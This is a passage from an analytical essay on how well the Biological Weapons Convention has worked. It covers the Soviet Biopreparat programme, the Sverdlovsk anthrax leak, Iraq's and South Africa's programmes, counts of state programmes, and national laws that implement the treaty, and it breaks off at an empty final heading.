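It is unclear how much of this the treaty caused. The Soviet Union hid almost everything military, and it was embarrassed about germ weapons long before 1972. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in 1938 that the country was fully prepared to use gas and bacteria against an aggressor who used them first, the Kremlin thought he had been grossly indiscreet. Biopreparat served a scientific purpose as well as concealment, because the army lacked molecular biologists and the civilian institutes had them. The factories may have stood idle because germs keep badly in storage, and progress was slow partly because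 of the damage Lysenko had done. Zilinskas directly links only the higher classification to the treaty, and that link is his inference.

Secrecy may also have helped the Soviet programme survive. In Washington, scientific advisers and civilian officials who thought germ weapons useless could examine the American programme and argue for closing it. Soviet officers had made the same argument in the 1960s and nearly won. After 1972 few people knew enough to make it, and according to CISSM's slides, the 15th Directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission and two or three Central Committee officials controlled policy. By pushing the programme further into hiding, the treaty may have protected it from critics who might have ended it on military grounds.

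The first known discussion of destroying the stocks took place in November 1986. According to CISSM, the Politburo took up the question because negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo allowed about 18 months for the destruction, but the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions. Destruction apparently began only in late 1989, and advanced research continued throughout.

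## How the Soviet violation was exposed and what it cost

The first strong evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. In April 1979 residents began dying of anthrax. The city had a military microbiology institute, in a closed area called Compound 19. News of the deaths reached the Western press early in 1980. That March, during the convention's first Review Conference in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had caught the disease from sick animals and tainted meat.

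### Tainted meat or an escaped aerosol

The meat story was believable because anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that spring. Local authorities put up posters about uninspected meat and burned the meat they found at road checkpoints. Eating anthrax mainly damages the gut, while inhaling it damages the lungs and chest. Hospital records could therefore have shown how the victims caught the disease, but the KGB had confiscated them.

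American intelligence agencies thought the victims had inhaled the spores. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress and the public, attributed the outbreak to a probable explosion at the military institute. Two years later, Soviet doctors toured the United States with a detailed account of their theory that contaminated meat had caused it. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had argued for closing the American programme, found their account plausible but wanted more evidence. He could not look for it in the city until June 1992.

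In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used other sources in place of the missing records. They checked a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, against gravestones and the notes local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead. In total, they identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

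They then worked out where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew (not the same 66 as the dead), 55 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another five lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

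| | Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Soviet doctors, 1988 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Explosion at the military institute | Infected animals and meat | Aerosol from Compound 19, cause unknown |
| Cases | Possibly 1,000 or more | 96 | 77 identified |
| Deaths | Hundreds | 64 | 66 |
| Spores released | Up to 10 kg | None | A few milligrams to nearly 1 gram |

The Soviet doctors gave the wrong cause for the deaths, though their count was almost right. The American agency identified the source but greatly overestimated the size of the release. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from a ceramics workshop 2.8 km downwind, where about 2 per cent of the workers died. They assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. Experiments on monkeys suggested that a tenfold change in dose shifts the death rate by 0.7 standard deviations. A death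 rate of 2 per cent is 2.05 standard deviations below one of 50 per cent, so the dose was about 2.9 (2.05 ÷ 0.7) tenfold steps below 8,000, or roughly nine spores per worker. Their model of how the cloud spread implied that about four billion spores had escaped, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions about the lethal dose made the estimate 150 times larger, which is still less than a ten-thousandth of the agency's 10 kg.

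The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quoted Meselson calling the result "definitive proof". The result proved where the spores came from, but not that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Officials at Compound 19 claimed they had been developing a vaccine, which Article I allows, and a release of less than a gram of spores could have come from a vaccine laboratory. Infection Control Today attributes the escape to a faulty filter at a plant producing spores, but the 1994 study did not establish this. That account comes from the defector Ken Alibek, who was not working in Sverdlovsk at the time.

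For a decade, foreign governments had good reason to suspect the Soviet Union but no proof. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, according to CISSM, and Soviet diplomats responded by accusing Washington of damaging the convention and détente. The Soviet Union was violating the convention while using its membership to deflect accusations, as critics of unverified pledges had feared.

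### Pasechnik's defection and the false reply

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain. British officials questioned him for months. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that his account showed London and Washington how much they had underestimated the programme. He could describe what the scientists were trying to make, which outsiders could not learn from satellite photographs.

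On 15 May 1990 the two governments delivered a joint démarche, or formal diplomatic protest, to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. CISSM summarises their message as a request to settle the matter quietly. That month Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page memorandum describing the programme. The memorandum included some false information and a claim that the Americans were running such a programme too.

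The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat, whose people were accused of the violation, drafted the government's official reply, a complete denial. Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, took the draft to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. By Alibek's account, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true". The Foreign Ministry sent the denial anyway.

When Western leaders raised the subject of biological weapons, Gorbachev first promised to find out. He later told them that his country had none and that he had heard the Americans did. He may not have known every detail, because the KGB and the Defence Ministry controlled most of the information that reached him, but after Zaikov's memorandum he knew enough to see that his denial was false.

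American and British specialists visited several Biopreparat institutes in 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. The Soviet side had insisted on return visits, and a delegation that included Alibek toured American sites that December. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he saw no sign of a weapons programme but that his superiors wanted a report accusing the United States anyway.

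### Why London and Washington pressed in private

The American government had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC in reports to Congress since January 1984, and according to NTI it repeated the charge in its 1990 compliance report and at the convention's 1991 Review Conference. But the British and American governments kept quiet about the new evidence and about how directly their leaders were confronting Gorbachev with it.

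The American and British governments kept the matter private mainly to protect Gorbachev. In 1990 he was letting Germany reunify and withdrawing from Eastern Europe, while the Baltic republics were trying to leave the Soviet Union. His opponents in the army and the KGB already thought he had given away too much. A public scandal over germ weapons could have weakened him, or made the US Senate less willing to approve treaties that would remove thousands of nuclear warheads and tanks. In private, the British were tougher than the Americans and opposed reciprocal visits.

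It was reasonable for Britain and the United States to press the Soviet Union privately in the summer of 1990, when other agreements mattered more and Gorbachev might have closed the biological weapons programme himself. Keeping the matter private was harder to defend after the first visits, because the Soviet officials who had lied to the inspectors faced no consequences. It also let the two governments turn to other business whenever they wanted, and by the mid-1990s they largely had.

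### Yeltsin's decree and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the 1979 outbreak. As president of Russia, he privately told British and American officials that the Soviet government had lied to them. On 11 April 1992 he issued a decree that ended offensive work and committed Russia to the convention, although the heads of the military programme and Biopreparat had advised him to continue the work. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible for the outbreak. CISSM credits American pressure for his public disclosures.

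Yeltsin put people who had reason to obstruct the decree in charge of carrying it out. The chairman of his new disarmament commission, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, came from the chemical weapons establishment and soon said he doubted that the anthrax had come from Compound 19. Yeltsin promised the Americans that he would fire Kuntsevich and several other generals, but he did not keep the promise. Russia also had to describe the old programme in its 1992 declaration to the convention's members, but it left much of it out.

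After another scientist from Pasechnik's institute defected, the American and British governments insisted on talks in Moscow. The United States, Britain and Russia signed the Trilateral Statement there in September 1992. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that some experimental production had lasted until March 1992. The statement allowed visits to any non-military biological site in Russia, with sampling and interviews, followed by similar visits to American and British sites. Visits to military laboratories were supposed to follow only after working groups had agreed on the principles for them.

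Alibek defected that autumn. He had held a higher post than Pasechnik and knew more about the system, and NTI attributes much of what outsiders know about it to his long debriefing. He also warned the Americans that Russia was keeping parts of the programme, and repeated the warning to a congressional committee in 1998. His testimony is strongest on the plants and projects he managed, and weaker on Russia after he left and on long-range missiles filled with germs, which, according to CISSM, he had not mentioned in his debriefings.

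Western teams visited civilian sites until 1994, and what they found supported the accusations, but they never inspected the military laboratories. Russian negotiators demanded agreement on detailed rules and definitions before any such visit, arguing that the lack of rules had led the earlier visitors to make false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. These demands look mainly like a way to stall, because the Defence Ministry was also overruling Russian diplomats on points they had already conceded, though a government with nothing to hide might also ask for reciprocal access.

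The trilateral process ended in 1996 without a finding on whether Russia was complying. Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that year to stop raising the subject. By then the Clinton administration had other priorities in Moscow, and the Trilateral Statement set no penalty for refusing a visit.

### What the violation cost

The main arms control agreements went ahead. The United States signed the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 1990 and the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991. By then it had known Pasechnik's story for over a year. START II followed in January 1993, four months after Russia admitted the violation. No evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union or Russia had to give up more missiles or tanks because of its germ weapons. All three treaties required inspections, but American negotiators had been demanding inspections for years and had already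 obtained them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Russia did face consequences on biological weapons themselves. It had to let foreign visitors into formerly secret laboratories and sign a humiliating admission. This fits the theory that a state loses trust mainly in the area where it cheated. But the same theory implies that Washington should have been especially wary of other Soviet weapons promises that lacked inspections, yet in the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush exchanged such promises with Gorbachev on short-range nuclear weapons.

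Some of the money went to Russia, where Western governments paid to convert former weapons institutes and employ their scientists because they feared that unpaid experts would work for Iran or Iraq. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush declined to certify that Russia was committed to its chemical and biological weapons obligations, which delayed some new disarmament aid until Congress permitted a waiver. This was one of the few financial penalties traceable even partly to the old programme, and it also delayed work that the United States wanted done.

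Later sanctions are less closely connected to the Soviet violation. In May 2024 the United States penalised three Russian government bodies and four companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons. The immediate reason was Russia's alleged use of the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, so these sanctions cannot count as punishment for the violation under Brezhnev.

In terms of the earlier model, Pasechnik's defection raised the chance of exposure (d) to nearly one, but the damage from exposure (R) stayed small because the governments accusing the Soviet Union had more important business with it. Soviet leaders could not have predicted these events in 1972, but they would have been right to expect that other countries would not shun a nuclear superpower over biological weapons.

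### What the treaty contributed

The treaty gave the accusers a standard for judging Soviet conduct. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that when the convention took effect in 1975, the issue became whether the Soviet Union was complying. Before then, a germ factory was a military threat to American analysts, but afterwards they could also argue that it was too large for any protective or peaceful purpose and ask Moscow to account for it. London and Washington could also demand that Moscow close its programme without offering to close one of their own in return.

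The treaty had less effect inside the Soviet government. It made the programme a concern of the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, because the US secretary of state, James Baker, kept asking him about it. But Shevardnadze was not among the only four people CISSM names who "know everything", and he had to press colleagues for information before he could answer Baker. An official in his position could argue that the violation was endangering relations with the West, but the record shows that he delivered the denial in 1990. The prospect of inspectors under the future chemical weapons treaty had already done more to persuade the Politburo to plan to destroy the stocks.

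The treaty was more useful to Yeltsin. He could end the programme by decree and present this as compliance with an existing obligation, without needing a new negotiation or a matching American concession.

The Soviet chemical weapons programme shows roughly what might have happened if the biological programme had been legal. No treaty yet banned possessing chemical weapons, so Gorbachev could acknowledge the Soviet stockpile in 1987 without admitting that the country had broken one. Moscow showed foreign visitors some of its munitions that year and in 1989 agreed to exchange data with Washington. The generals then resisted destroying the stockpile, and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018 suggests that Russia kept some nerve agents secret. Still, international inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed the roughly 40,000 tonnes it had declared, while nobody has confirmed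 anything comparable about its biological weapons.

The ban on biological weapons may therefore have made it harder for Russia to account honestly for the Soviet programme, because every document it released would have been evidence of a violation. But if the programme had been legal, the United States might have revived its own in response, and the Soviet Union could have demanded something in return for closing its factories. The comparison with chemical weapons is also imperfect, because a chemical treaty with inspectors was nearly complete and both sides had stocks to trade. On balance, the convention probably helped to end the programme once the Soviet system was collapsing, but then made it harder to find out what had survived.

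### Present accusations and denials

In its April 2025 compliance report, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. It describes the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled" and judges that Russia can now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. The public evidence falls well short of proving this. It includes costly renovation at the military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, and annual declarations that have never mentioned any Defence Ministry site. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

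A country modernising its biodefence would also renovate a virology institute, so the building work proves little. The omissions are more suspicious, because Russia promised to declare such sites and the Soviet Union hid a real programme by not declaring them. American officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but their record is mixed. They were right that the Soviet Union had a large secret programme. But in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency also accused Moscow of making fungal poisons and supplying them to allies in Southeast Asia, and CISSM found that the Soviet programme had never produced them.

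Russia denies having biological weapons. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the 2021 edition of the American report as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Moscow still accuses the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, although the Security Council rejected its request for an inquiry in 2022. In June 2026 the departing US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material on about 40 American-supported laboratories there, as Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* (2026) reports. The newspaper describes research on pathogens, which the convention permits for peaceful purposes. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov nevertheless presented American silence as proof that Washington could not dispute Russia's facts. Each government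 now demands answers from the other, but the U.S. State Department records no talks with Russia in 2024 about Russian compliance.

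## Iraq, South Africa and the number of programmes since 1975

The Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower, too powerful for other governments to shun, so its conduct is a poor guide to how the Biological Weapons Convention affects other states. Iraq and South Africa, both weaker, also built germ weapons after signing the convention. South Africa was a full member, but Iraq had not ratified it.

### Iraq between signature and ratification

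Iraq signed the convention in 1972 and started a weapons programme about two years later. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 1* attributes this to a perceived threat from Iran and Israel. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, dates this first programme from 1974 to 1978 and says it closed mainly for lack of progress. Iraq tried again in 1985, during its war with Iran, under the organisation that already made its chemical weapons. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had wanted a stopgap deterrent because a nuclear weapon would take so long.

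A state that has signed a treaty like this one becomes a full party only when it ratifies. Until then, international law forbids it to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This rule is in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and most lawyers think it applies to all states. Building an arsenal of the banned weapon looks like an obvious breach. Iraq could have replied that the treaty gives parties time to destroy old stocks, so a stock built before ratification does not defeat its purpose. That is a weak excuse for a government that began its programme after signing, but nobody could have tested it under the treaty, because its complaint procedures apply only between full parties.

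Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but the treaty didn't restrain it either. Between 1981 and 1991 it used more than 101,000 chemical munitions, many of them against Iran. UN investigators confirmed the attacks before the war ended, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. Iraqi leaders had little reason to fear that a secret germ programme would bring harsher penalties than the open use of gas.

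Iraq's biological weapons programme was small. Poor Toulabi estimates that it had around 100 staff, only a quarter of whom worked on research, production, testing or filling weapons. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had filled about 200 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads, which were poorly designed for spreading germs.

### How inspectors found the Iraqi programme

After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council required it to give up its biological weapons, supervised by a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and invited it to ratify the convention. Iraq told the Council in April 1991 that it had no such weapons, and ratified in June. When inspectors arrived in August, officials admitted to some military research but called it defensive. They said Al Hakam, their main germ factory, made animal feed.

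The inspectors made their breakthrough by tracing purchases. In the late 1980s Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Officials said it was for hospitals, but Iraqi hospitals needed well under a tonne a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within days Iraq admitted that it had put the agents into bombs and warheads, and it handed over crates of documents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

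The inspectors took four years to establish this, even though they could enter any site and had economic sanctions behind them, powers that no peacetime treaty would give. But they had extracted the main admission about production before Kamel defected, so a determined inspectorate can find a germ programme without an informant at the top.

Iraq seems to have destroyed its biological weapons long before it admitted having had them. According to NTI's *Iraq Biological Overview*, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. So Iraq disarmed at about the time it became a full member. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the arrival of inspectors explain this much better than ratification, which itself resulted from the defeat. Because Iraq destroyed the weapons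 in secret, it could not prove afterwards that they were gone, and the United States gave Iraq's supposed weapons programmes as its principal reason for invading.

### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa ratified the convention in 1975, so it was clearly bound by it. In 1981 the defence minister, Magnus Malan, approved a secret chemical and biological programme called Project Coast. A committee of senior officers supervised the programme but left most technical decisions to its manager, an army doctor named Wouter Basson. Much of the public evidence comes from Basson's later criminal trial, which is also the basis for a large part of the history in *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002).

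The officers justified the project as defence. South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces with Cuban and Soviet support, and the army said it feared that these forces had chemical weapons. Soldiers would need masks, detectors and antidotes, and scientists would have to test them. Some of the work was protective, but the project also ran laboratories behind front companies, and the University of Bradford describes the project's focus as poisons for killing the state's enemies at home and abroad. In 1998 South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined a list of items that one laboratory had supplied in 1989. The list included cigarettes contaminated with anthrax and sugar contaminated with salmonella, neither of which was needed to test protective equipment.

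These were small quantities, but assassination is not a peaceful purpose under Article I. South Africa had accepted a ban on exactly this work, and there is no sign that the ban made Malan or his officers hesitate, though a sceptic might say that a treaty about weapons of war would never have stopped a few murders.

South Africa's Project Coast, like the Soviet programme, bypassed the people who might have objected. Poor Toulabi reports that its two main laboratories had around 160 technical employees, few of whom knew about the offensive work. Reputation was also a weak restraint. Apartheid had already brought South Africa an arms embargo, trade sanctions and wide diplomatic isolation, so its government had less standing to lose by breaking another rule.

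The project ended because white rule was ending. The outgoing government wound it down partly to hide it from the public and partly to keep the weapons from its successor. Poor Toulabi dates the end to 1993, and the University of Bradford to 1995. Britain and the United States privately pressed South Africa about the programme in 1994, but their main worry was that its scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. No member lodged a formal complaint under the convention. A South African court acquitted Basson in 2002.

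### Counting the programmes

The figure of three violators among 189 members leaves out programmes outside the convention. A fair count has to include these, and whoever makes it must decide how to treat rumours. In *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, Carus (2017) traced each accusation in other experts' lists of suspects back to its source, then graded the states by the strength of the evidence. He concluded that twenty-three had, probably had or possibly had a programme, three considered one and decided against it, and eighteen had never had one. The number active at any one time ranged from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect.

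Poor Toulabi covers a shorter period, from 1946 to 2010, and counts a state only if there is good evidence that it decided to seek biological weapons or was seeking them. That leaves eleven states, with China's status undetermined. Four of them (Britain, France, Canada and the United States) had stopped before the convention took effect. The table shows the other seven and their standing under the convention.

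| State | Years of programme, according to Poor Toulabi | Standing under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | Before 1946 to at least 2010 | Member from 1975 |
| Israel | 1948 to at least 2010 | Never signed |
| Egypt | 1958 to at least 2010 | Signed in 1972, never ratified |
| North Korea | 1964 to at least 2010 | Member from 1987 |
| Iraq | 1974–1978 and 1985–1991 | Signed in 1972, member from 1991 |
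| Rhodesia | 1976–1979 | Not a member |
| South Africa | 1981–1993 | Member from 1975 |

Five states therefore had programmes when the convention took effect. Two more started afterwards and Iraq started a second time, while three states stopped for good. Four programmes were still running in 2010 if the dates are right, but some of the dates are doubtful. The entry for Egypt depends heavily on President Anwar Sadat's 1972 remark that Egypt had the instruments of biological warfare "in the refrigerator", which could describe a defensive laboratory's collection of germs. Poor Toulabi calls this entry uncertain.

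The convention did little to end the programmes in Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq. The first two ended when white minority rule did, and Iraq's ended with its defeat. Poor Toulabi concludes that the convention did not directly lead any state to give up biological weapons, though it may have discouraged others from starting programmes.

The start dates give that possibility some support. States began five new programmes in the 29 years from 1946 to 1974, but only three in the 36 years from 1975 to 2010, counting Iraq's second attempt. No state on the list has begun one since 1985, although far more countries now have the biologists and equipment. But eight starts are very few. If they had been spread at random over the 65 years, three or fewer would have come after 1974 about a quarter of the time.

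A statistical test in the same work gives a more impressive result. It estimates how likely a state was to start a biological weapons programme in any given year up to 2000, allowing for differences in wealth, borders, domestic unrest and nuclear-armed allies. Members of the convention were about a fifth as likely to start one as otherwise similar non-members (a ratio of 0.209). However, the same test on an older list of programmes, by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, gave a ratio of 0.939, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The newer list is more carefully researched, but a finding that changes this much when a few countries are coded differently is weak evidence. South Africa is the only state on the newer list that started a programme while it was a full member.

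### Why the count proves so little

Some programmes may be missing from every list. In his 2018 slides, *Biological weapons*, Carus notes that most past programmes were small and that outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended. A laboratory the size of South Africa's would be hard to find today, which may partly explain why no new programmes are known to have started since 1985.

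The lists also wrongly include some states. Horowitz and Narang included nine states, among them Cuba, Libya and Vietnam, that Poor Toulabi removed for lack of evidence. American and British experts who went to Libya after it renounced its chemical and nuclear programmes in 2003 found that its long-suspected biological programme did not exist. There is no good way to tell whether such false accusations, which make the convention look worse than it is, outweigh the undiscovered programmes that make it look better.

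The selection effect is a bigger problem for the statistical test. A government that wants germ weapons has a reason to stay out of the convention, as Israel has done, or to sign without ratifying, as Egypt has done. The test controls for wealth and borders but cannot control for how much a government wanted the weapons. In the same test, having a nuclear-armed ally reduced the chance of starting a biological programme by more than half, which suggests that many states did not start one because they already felt safe.

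Many governments may also have concluded that biological weapons were not worth having. Britain, France and Canada all stopped before there was a treaty, partly because of changing budgets and military priorities. According to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017), most known programmes since 1945 had only crude means of spreading germs. If the weapons were losing their appeal anyway, the number of programmes would have fallen without the convention. But this explanation fits armies better than secret services. South Africa wanted its poisons for murder, so they did not need to work on a battlefield.

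In recent compliance reports, the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes and raises questions about China and Iran. The other members of the convention, about 98 per cent of the total, are not under suspicion. This is weak evidence that the treaty works, because nearly all states would look innocent without it. In 1974, the last full year before the treaty took effect, five of roughly 140 states had a programme on Poor Toulabi's dates, so more than 96 per cent did not.

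A reader should therefore become only slightly more confident that the convention restrains states. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent, and thinks a clean record would be 90 per cent likely if the convention worked and 75 per cent likely if it did not. Her confidence should rise to about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, but the change stays small as long as the record is nearly as likely whether or not the convention works.

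Among the seven states in the table, there is no clear case of a pledge causing a state to give up a weapon it wanted. Boris Yeltsin's 1992 decree comes closest, but he issued it after the Soviet state had collapsed, and the American government doubts that Russia carried it out.

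## National laws that carry the ban to people and laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention creates no crimes and no court to try individuals. South Africa and the Soviet Union had both accepted it, but the people who ran Project Coast and Biopreparat risked no prison sentence under it. Article IV should cover such people through national law, because it obliges each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities at home.

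Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists Article IV as one of four "functional substitutes" for the verification that the treaty lacks. It adds that "prevent" is a much stricter demand than "prohibit". A state can prohibit germ weapons by passing a law, but preventing them also takes regulators, police and courts. But Article IV only requires a state to act against people under its control, and gives nobody the power to enforce the ban against the state itself.

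### From the treaty to a prison sentence

A state usually needs a statute to carry out its treaty duty, because courts generally won't punish conduct unless a law has made it a crime and set a penalty. Baroness Tweedsmuir, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords in January 1974 that Britain had to make the necessary legal provisions before it could ratify the convention, according to Hansard (1974), the record of parliamentary debates. The Biological Weapons Act became law the next month.

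The United States passed its law fifteen years after ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Earlier attempts in 1973 and 1980 had failed. Article IV calls for "any necessary measures", so a government can claim that its existing laws are enough. The Reagan administration made this claim, citing laws on subjects such as arms exports, toxic substances and pesticides. In the Congressional Record (1990), Robert Kastenmeier, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that these laws did not cover all the agents in the convention and that no statute stopped a citizen from making a biological weapon. Senator Herb Kohl, who sponsored it in the Senate, was more cautious about whether Article IV required such a law. Kohl (1989) wrote that many observers and several nations thought it did.

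To enforce a statute, regulators also need to know which laboratories hold dangerous germs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly holds a listed germ or toxin without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. The offense doesn't depend on the holder's purpose, which is the hardest thing to prove in policing the convention.

Under the UK's *Biological Weapons Act 1974*, a magistrate can authorise police who suspect a weapon to enter a building by force, take samples and seize documents and equipment. A prosecutor then has to persuade a court that no peaceful purpose justified what the accused was holding.

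It is hard to say how many of the convention's 189 members have laws that work like this. Members are supposed to list their laws in annual confidence-building declarations, but in recent years only somewhat more than half have submitted declarations. A count would also depend on whether a general law against spreading disease is enough. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states, including those outside the convention, to pass laws against biological weapons. But the resolution concerns "non-state actors", such as terrorists and smugglers, so a government can comply without restricting its own weapons laboratories.

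### Britain, the United States, Russia and China

The table compares the main laws in four countries.

| | Britain | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | 1974 Act | Act of 1989, passed in 1990 | 1992 decree and 1996 criminal code | 2001 criminal law amendment and 2021 Biosecurity Law |
| Whom they bind | Any person, but not the Crown | "Whoever" commits the offence | State bodies (decree) and individuals (code) | Everyone, with separate rules for the armed forces |
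| What they ban | Making, acquiring or keeping the weapons; arming others (since 2001) | The same, and helping a foreign state | Making, acquiring or selling weapons that a treaty forbids | Illegal handling of pathogens (2001); making, holding or using the weapons (2021) |
| Defence allowed | Protective or other peaceful purpose | The same, and genuine research | Whatever the treaty permits | Official permission (2001); none stated (2021) |
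| Maximum sentence | Life | Life | Ten years for making them | Death, in the gravest cases |
| Who can prosecute an official | Prosecutors with the Attorney General's consent | Justice Department | State prosecutors | State prosecutors, or military ones for soldiers |

In December 1973, before any of these laws existed, the British opposition MP Brynmor John identified their main weakness. He proposed that the Act should bind the Crown, meaning the government itself. He argued that the main producer of biological weapons was always a government, and that leaving it out would fatally weaken the law. The Home Office minister David Lane replied that Article I of the convention already bound the government, and asked what penalty a government could impose on itself (Hansard, 1973).

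Lane was right that fining the government would be pointless, but a court can still imprison an official. The Act says that "no person" shall make the weapons, and John pointed out that a serviceman could therefore go to prison for something his government could lawfully order him to do. Nobody knows how far the Crown's exemption would protect a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, because no court has had to decide. In England and Wales the Attorney General must also consent to any prosecution. The Attorney General is supposed to decide independently, but is a member of the government that would have given the order.

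The American law has no general exemption for the government, and its main offence, Section 175, has no exception for authorised work. A neighbouring section, which bars people such as convicted criminals from having listed germs, exempts "duly authorized" government activity, and another lets the health secretary authorise work on smallpox. Because Congress wrote exceptions into those sections but not into Section 175, an official who made a weapon could not easily rely on his superiors' permission alone. He could still claim a protective purpose, as the Bush administration did for its secret biodefence projects. The Justice Department would decide whether to believe him, and the president could pardon him.

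Russia's first measure was aimed at its own weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin's decree of April 1992 forbade biological work on Russian territory that breached the convention, but it was an order to the state and set no prison term. Article 355 of the criminal code, which took effect in 1997, added a prison term of five to ten years. It makes no exception for officials, so on paper it binds the state's weapons scientists more clearly than the British Act does. But prosecutors depend on the president, and his government denies having a weapons programme for them to investigate.

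China joined the convention in 1984 but wrote the ban into its law much later. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites a 2001 amendment to the criminal law, which made the "illegal" manufacture, trade, transport, storage or release of toxic substances and pathogens a crime against public security. A laboratory with official permission is not normally acting illegally, so this offence does not readily apply to a state programme.

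China's Biosecurity Law is much closer to the convention. It took effect in April 2021, and legislators amended it in 2024 (NPC Observer, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). Article 61 forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons, or to finance or help others to get them (China Daily, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020). The article makes no exception for the state, but it sets no penalty. Another article refers serious violations to the criminal law, which has no separate offence of making a biological weapon.

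The Chinese text of Article 87 of China's Biosecurity Law leaves the biosecurity activities of the People's Liberation Army and the People's Armed Police to separate rules, which the Central Military Commission is to write in line with the law's principles. The commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands both forces. Those principles surely include a ban on biological weapons, so Article 87 doesn't permit the army to make them. But the commission writes the rules against a military programme that it would itself order, and the law doesn't require it to publish them.

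In China, the military prosecutors who would handle a case against a soldier belong to the same chain of command as the soldier. The British Act, by contrast, originally added biological weapons offences to the short list of grave crimes, such as genocide, that courts-martial generally could not try. This kept officers from judging one another, though it did not bring the government under the law.

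### Soviet law after 1975

President George H. W. Bush signed the American law on 22 May 1990, a week after the United States and Britain had privately confronted the Soviet Union about its germ weapons. The Soviet Union was still considering such a law, fifteen years after the convention took effect. Each Soviet republic had its own criminal code, and Russia's, dating from 1960, did not outlaw making biological weapons.

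Soviet law made it a crime to reveal the programme, which was a state secret. The code also counted flight abroad as a form of treason, which could carry the death penalty, so Vladimir Pasechnik risked execution by defecting to Britain in 1989. But his former superiors had committed no crime under Soviet law by preparing to make anthrax by the ton.

A statute would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, since Soviet prosecutors took direction from the Communist Party. But it might have made the programme harder to staff, because a crime in the published code would have been more difficult to hide from Biopreparat's scientists than the treaty was.

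### Whom prosecutors have reached

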